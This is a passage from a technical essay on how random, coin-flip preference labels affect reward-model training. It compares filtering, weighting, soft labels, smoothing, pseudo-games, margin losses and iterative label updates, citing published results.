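The paper's theoretical argument for the filter is also weaker than the experiment. It uses the difference between the loss on one recorded label and the loss averaged over many annotators. For a pair with gap Δ, this difference is (1 − p)·Δ, so it is zero when the two rewards are equal and largest at a gap of about 1.3 if p = σ(Δ). The paper reaches the opposite conclusion by averaging (1 − p)² and Δ² separately and multiplying the averages, as though the two were unrelated. A better argument for removing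 close pairs is that a random label on one produces a full-sized gradient update in an arbitrary direction.

This filter uses the gap and ignores the label, so it would keep a mislabelled pair with a large gap, such as the one about studying for a test.

Liu and colleagues did check labels when they curated Skywork's data, keeping 26 million of the 40 million pairs they gathered. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled a small part and language models labelled the rest, guided by similar human-labelled examples. Over eight rounds, the researchers found pairs that their current reward model got wrong and had the language models label more pairs like them. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the labels on the remaining pairs without human help.

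In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding curated pairs improved on the model trained on the small starting set, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't. A reward model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the total, beat the previous best open model, which was almost nine times as large. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels must have been wrong, since reversing coin-flip labels wouldn't have helped on average.

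For coin-flip pairs, though, this kind of check can do harm. In the second stage, a pair counts as consistent with the reward model if the model gives the recorded choice a probability above 0.5, even if it is only 0.51. A random label agrees with such a slight preference about half the time, and the filter keeps the labels that agree and rejects or flips the rest. If the model slightly favors long answers, labels that were evenly split between long and short answers all favor long ones after filtering. Labels that would have cancelled out now consistently support a shortcut, as in the third and fourth rows of the table of training steps.

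Nobody has measured how often this happened. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 gives a hint, because it tests whether a model gives similar rewards to equally good answers. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained without flipped labels scored higher overall than all 12 models that Liu and colleagues compared it with, but nine of them scored higher on Ties. Several of those nine are much larger, so the curation may not be the reason for the Skywork model's lower Ties score.

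Developers can weight each pair instead of keeping or dropping it. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn the weights from a small set of trusted labels. They train a reward model on the weighted pairs, measure its loss on the trusted set, and calculate how that loss would change if each pair counted slightly more or less. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss and repeat.

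Weighting 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, using trusted labels on science, mathematics and coding, reduced the loss on unseen trusted pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that scored every response equally would have a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned little about those pairs from the unweighted votes. When the researchers mixed in votes that the site had flagged as coming from bots or other adversarial users, the weights on those votes fell and performance recovered in almost all cases. A simple formula that predicts weights from the text of a pair also worked on new data and on models up to 14 times as large, so developers don't have to repeat the compute-intensive step of learning the weights for each model.

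A low weight makes the model learn a random label more slowly, but doesn't change what the model eventually learns from it. If the model can fit a pair independently of the others, a weight of 0.1 makes the reward gap take ten times as long to reach any given size. After long training, the gap is smaller by log 10, or about 2.3, but it still grows. Learned weights could also favor coin-flip pairs whose random labels happen to suit the trusted set. Driss and colleagues found a related problem in simpler methods that keep only the highest-scoring pairs. When those methods kept few pairs, they favored longer responses.

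### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the recorded choice with a target y between 0 and 1. The loss becomes

−y·log σ(Δ) − (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − y. With y = 0.5, the derivative is zero when the rewards are equal and has the same sign as Δ otherwise, so training always closes the gap. This is exactly the average derivative for endless fair coin flips on the same pair, without the jitter that individual flips cause. Repeated passes don't inflate the gap either, because fitting this label perfectly means giving both responses the same reward.

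Cohere used soft labels to train the reward model for *Command A*. Gold-standard pairs got a target of 0.999, and gold-standard ties got 0.5. Other targets came from the strength of human preferences or from ensembles of reward models. With a target of 0.999, the best-fitting reward gap is 6.9 instead of infinite, as it would be with a target of 1.

Cohere trained in two stages to avoid the memorisation that had ruined a second pass over the same data. The model first made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble had relabelled. It then trained on about 350,000 high-quality pairs at a much lower learning rate. When the ensemble contradicted a human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage instead of discarding it. The model scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, but this score doesn't show how much the tied pairs contributed.

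How much harm a soft label does depends on whether the tie is real. If annotators marked the two Go programs as equal because they missed the bug, a target of 0.5 teaches the model that the bug doesn't matter, whereas removing the pair would only waste it. A 0.5 target is therefore best reserved for pairs with positive evidence of a tie, such as an even split among careful annotators. A small gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses is weak evidence of a tie.

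### Label smoothing

Uniform label smoothing gives every pair the same soft target. With smoothing of 0.1, the chosen response gets 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1, so the best-fitting margin on a pair with one label is

log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

(Some software splits the 0.1 between the two responses, which gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05 and a limit of 2.9.) Smoothing stops the gap from growing indefinitely, but the model still gives the winner of a coin flip a 90 percent chance of being preferred. Clear pairs get the same limit, even if 99 percent of people would agree on them. Smoothing is useful when developers don't know which labels are random, but it doesn't bring the gap on a coin-flip pair to zero.

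Statisticians who rank players from paired comparisons have long faced the same problem, because a player who has won every game gets an infinite rating. One remedy is to add fictitious results, called pseudo-games, split evenly between the two sides. Adding one eighth of a win for each side to a single real win gives the winner 1.125 wins out of 1.25 games, or 90 percent, which is the same target as smoothing of 0.1.

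The two methods differ when a pair has more votes. If 100 annotators all choose A, the same pseudo-games allow a reward gap of up to 6.7, because they are a tiny share of the data. Smoothing changes all 100 labels and keeps the limit at 2.2. For datasets with several votes per pair, pseudo-games are the better choice. Adding half a vote to each side turns a 3–0 result into a target of 0.875 and leaves a 2–2 result at 0.5.

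### Using the strength of preferences

If annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, training can give weak preferences less weight instead of removing them. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplies the ordinary loss by the rating m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". At the same reward margin, a "slightly better" pair therefore produces a third of the gradient of a "much better" pair. Llama 2's margin loss, −log σ(margin − m), instead subtracts m from the reward margin.

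Wang and colleagues compared the two against the ordinary loss, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 6,766 training pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent. "Difficult chat" is a category in which both responses may look good. For the last column, they first trained the model to predict helpfulness scores.

| Loss | Overall | Difficult chat | Overall, after training on helpfulness scores |
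|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best both times, by about a point. We can learn little from these runs about how it handles coin flips, because the researchers had already removed the pairs with an average rating of zero. If they had kept those pairs, the loss would have given them zero weight, which has the same effect as removing them.

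Weighting by strength also changes what the rewards mean. Suppose 60 percent of annotators slightly prefer A and 40 percent strongly prefer B. If the scaled loss counts a strong preference three times as much as a slight one, training on each annotator's label gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 1.2, so the model learns that A wins a third of the time. That may be a sensible way to serve users, but the model's output is no longer a preference probability.

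Strength ratings are hard to compare between annotators, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using signals such as response time or annotator agreement only to rank comparisons by strength, and only within groups of similar comparisons. Training then encourages the reward gaps to follow that order. Coin-flip pairs should end up with the smallest gaps in their group if the signal identifies them. But annotators can also be slow because the text is long or because a pair with a clear answer is difficult to judge.

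### Why a required margin makes coin flips worse

The margin loss is risky if m is positive on a coin-flip pair, because it requires a reward gap between two equally preferred responses. If the pair has a single label and the model can fit it, the gap grows faster than under the ordinary loss, as the earlier calculation for Llama 2's loss showed.

Repeated labels don't fully solve this. The average push is still zero at equal rewards, but each label now moves the gap by σ(m) times the step size η, which is 0.73η for m = 1 instead of 0.5η. The pull back towards zero is also weaker. The earlier jitter calculation then gives a variance of about

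η·σ(m)² / [2·σ(m)·(1 − σ(m))] = η·e^m / 2.

At η = 0.1, a required margin of 1 raises the typical gap from 0.22 to 0.37.

Llama 2's version avoids some of the damage by setting m to zero for the weakest preferences. The HelpSteer2-Preference version required a margin of at least 1, even for "slightly better". That may be why it did worse than the ordinary loss on difficult chat, although the 1.8-point difference could also be due to chance.

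### Flipping, smoothing and adaptive margins compared

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the ten-model study, sets the required margin separately for each pair. This adaptive margin is the ensemble's mean margin μ, so it is close to zero for ambiguous pairs. The printed formula puts μ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, so the researchers presumably put it inside, as Llama 2 does.

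They also tried flipping the labels of the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest mean margins, and using σ(μ) as a soft label. The soft label is sensible for all three of their example pairs: 0.5007 for the two questions about running, 0.003 for the mislabelled pair about studying, and 0.9999 for a pair where one response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the other complies.

The table shows how language models trained with each method compared with ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts per column. Each entry gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

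| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Flipping and adaptive margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 |
| Soft labels from the ensemble | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Correcting wrong labels explains most of the gain on harmlessness, where soft labels did only slightly better than flipping. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, soft labels had a win rate of 55.3 percent and flipping had 55.2 percent. These experiments therefore give little evidence that softening the coin-flip labels helped by itself.

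The methods also differed in stability. On HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell after the first epoch, while the three methods that corrected or softened labels stayed steady. With the adaptive margin alone, accuracy also fell, but by less, and Wang and colleagues note that the margin doesn't stop a model from learning wrong labels. In an earlier experiment, they trained language models without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Those trained on the ordinary and margin rewards drifted rapidly and erratically late in training, while those trained on the other three rewards drifted gradually.

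### Labels that the model updates itself

*Iterative Data Smoothing* needs no ensemble, because the reward model revises the labels as it trains. After each epoch, Zhu and colleagues replace every label y with

(1 − β)·y + β·σ(Δ),

where β sets how far the label moves towards the model's current prediction. They used β = 0.7 for their language-model experiments. If the model keeps predicting 0.55 for a response labelled 1, the label falls to 0.69, then 0.59, then 0.56. If it keeps predicting 0.1, the label falls to 0.12 in three epochs, so the method can also correct mistakes.

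Their analysis explains why this should protect rarely compared responses. When annotators have compared two responses many times, the rewards adjust quickly and fit the data before the labels move far. With few comparisons, the labels move faster than the rewards and drift to 0.5, which leaves the rewards nearly equal. This difference is temporary, because the only state in which nothing changes is equal rewards with every label at 0.5. Training therefore has to stop before the method erases real preferences as well.

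Zhu and colleagues tested this on prompts and responses from Anthropic's data, with labels generated from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs. With updated labels, the test loss fell and then levelled off. Language models trained on the resulting rewards also kept improving, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, while those trained with ordinary reward models began to get worse after a few thousand steps. The researchers restored the best checkpoint after each epoch, which would have prevented some of the damage from bad label updates.

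The weakness of this method is that it updates labels using the model's own predictions. If the model has learned to favor length and gives the long answer in a coin-flip pair a probability of 0.8, the label moves towards 0.8, and the pair then does little to correct that preference. The method suits random labels that the model hasn't yet learned from, which is another reason to start updating labels after the first pass.

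### Penalties on large gaps

Developers can also penalise the gaps directly. In a Bayesian reward model, this penalty comes from a prior belief about how large the gaps are likely to be. If the prior on Δ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the penalty is Δ² / (2τ²). With τ = 2, the best-fitting gap is 1.0 after one label and 2.6 after ten unanimous labels. The prior loses influence as the evidence grows, as pseudo-games do but smoothing does not.

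That advantage disappears if developers add the penalty every time a label appears, because a pair with ten labels is then penalized ten times. The penalty also has to act on the difference between the two rewards. The sum-to-zero penalty described earlier acts on their average, so it limits gaps only indirectly. Like smoothing, a penalty reduces the gap on a coin flip and on a clear pair by the same amount if each has one label and they are equally easy to fit.

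### Split votes as information

The main objection to removing coin-flip pairs is that a split vote can reflect a real difference in people's preferences. If half of a reward model's users like long answers and half like short ones, only the disputed pairs show this. Without them, the model learns about length only from pairs where the better length is obvious, and it may apply what it learns to everyone.

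Removal also distorts the pairs that remain. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A in each of many similar pairs, and the developers keep only the pairs on which three annotators agree. All three choose A with probability 0.512 and B with probability 0.008, so 98.5 percent of the remaining pairs favor A. The best-fitting gap rises from 1.39 to 4.16, three times the correct value. In general, keeping only pairs on which all k annotators agree multiplies the gap by k. A filter meant to prevent overconfidence on coin-flip pairs can therefore cause overconfidence on the others. Removing random labels can also make a dataset separable, which leaves the gaps without a limit.

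A soft label equal to the share of votes avoids both problems. A 6–4 split becomes a target of 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and the disputed pairs still counteract the length shortcut. Training on every annotator's label separately has the same effect on average.

This reply only partly answers the objection. The target is 0.5 both when people are evenly divided and when nobody can tell the two responses apart. Developers who need to distinguish these cases need a model that gives each response more than one number, such as the distributional rewards described earlier. There is also a practical reason to remove coin-flip pairs, because data with one label per pair has no vote shares to use, and a wrongly assigned 0.5 does more harm than a missing pair.

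The table shows how to treat each source of random labels. The last row covers the most common situation, a dataset with one label per pair and no record of how sure the annotator was.

| Source of the random label | Treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good or near-identical responses | Soft label of 0.5, or removal, especially before using NormBT, which gives near-duplicates more weight | Requires a tie option or repeated labels, and a false tie teaches the model to ignore a real difference |
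| Different flaws that are hard to weigh against each other | Share of several votes as a soft label, with pseudo-votes | Several annotators per pair |
| Annotators divided by taste | Share of votes as a soft label, or distributional rewards | Several annotators per pair, and a single reward still can't show that people disagree |
| An important difference that annotators missed | New labels from people with more time, expertise or tools | The most expensive labelling, and soft labels would make the error permanent |
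| Careless annotators or bots | Lower weights or removal, based on repeated questions or a trusted set | Requires records of who gave each label, or trusted data, and loses some good labels |
| Unknown | One pass through the data, with mild smoothing or a small penalty on gaps | Gaps on clear pairs become too small, and gaps on coin-flip pairs don't reach zero |
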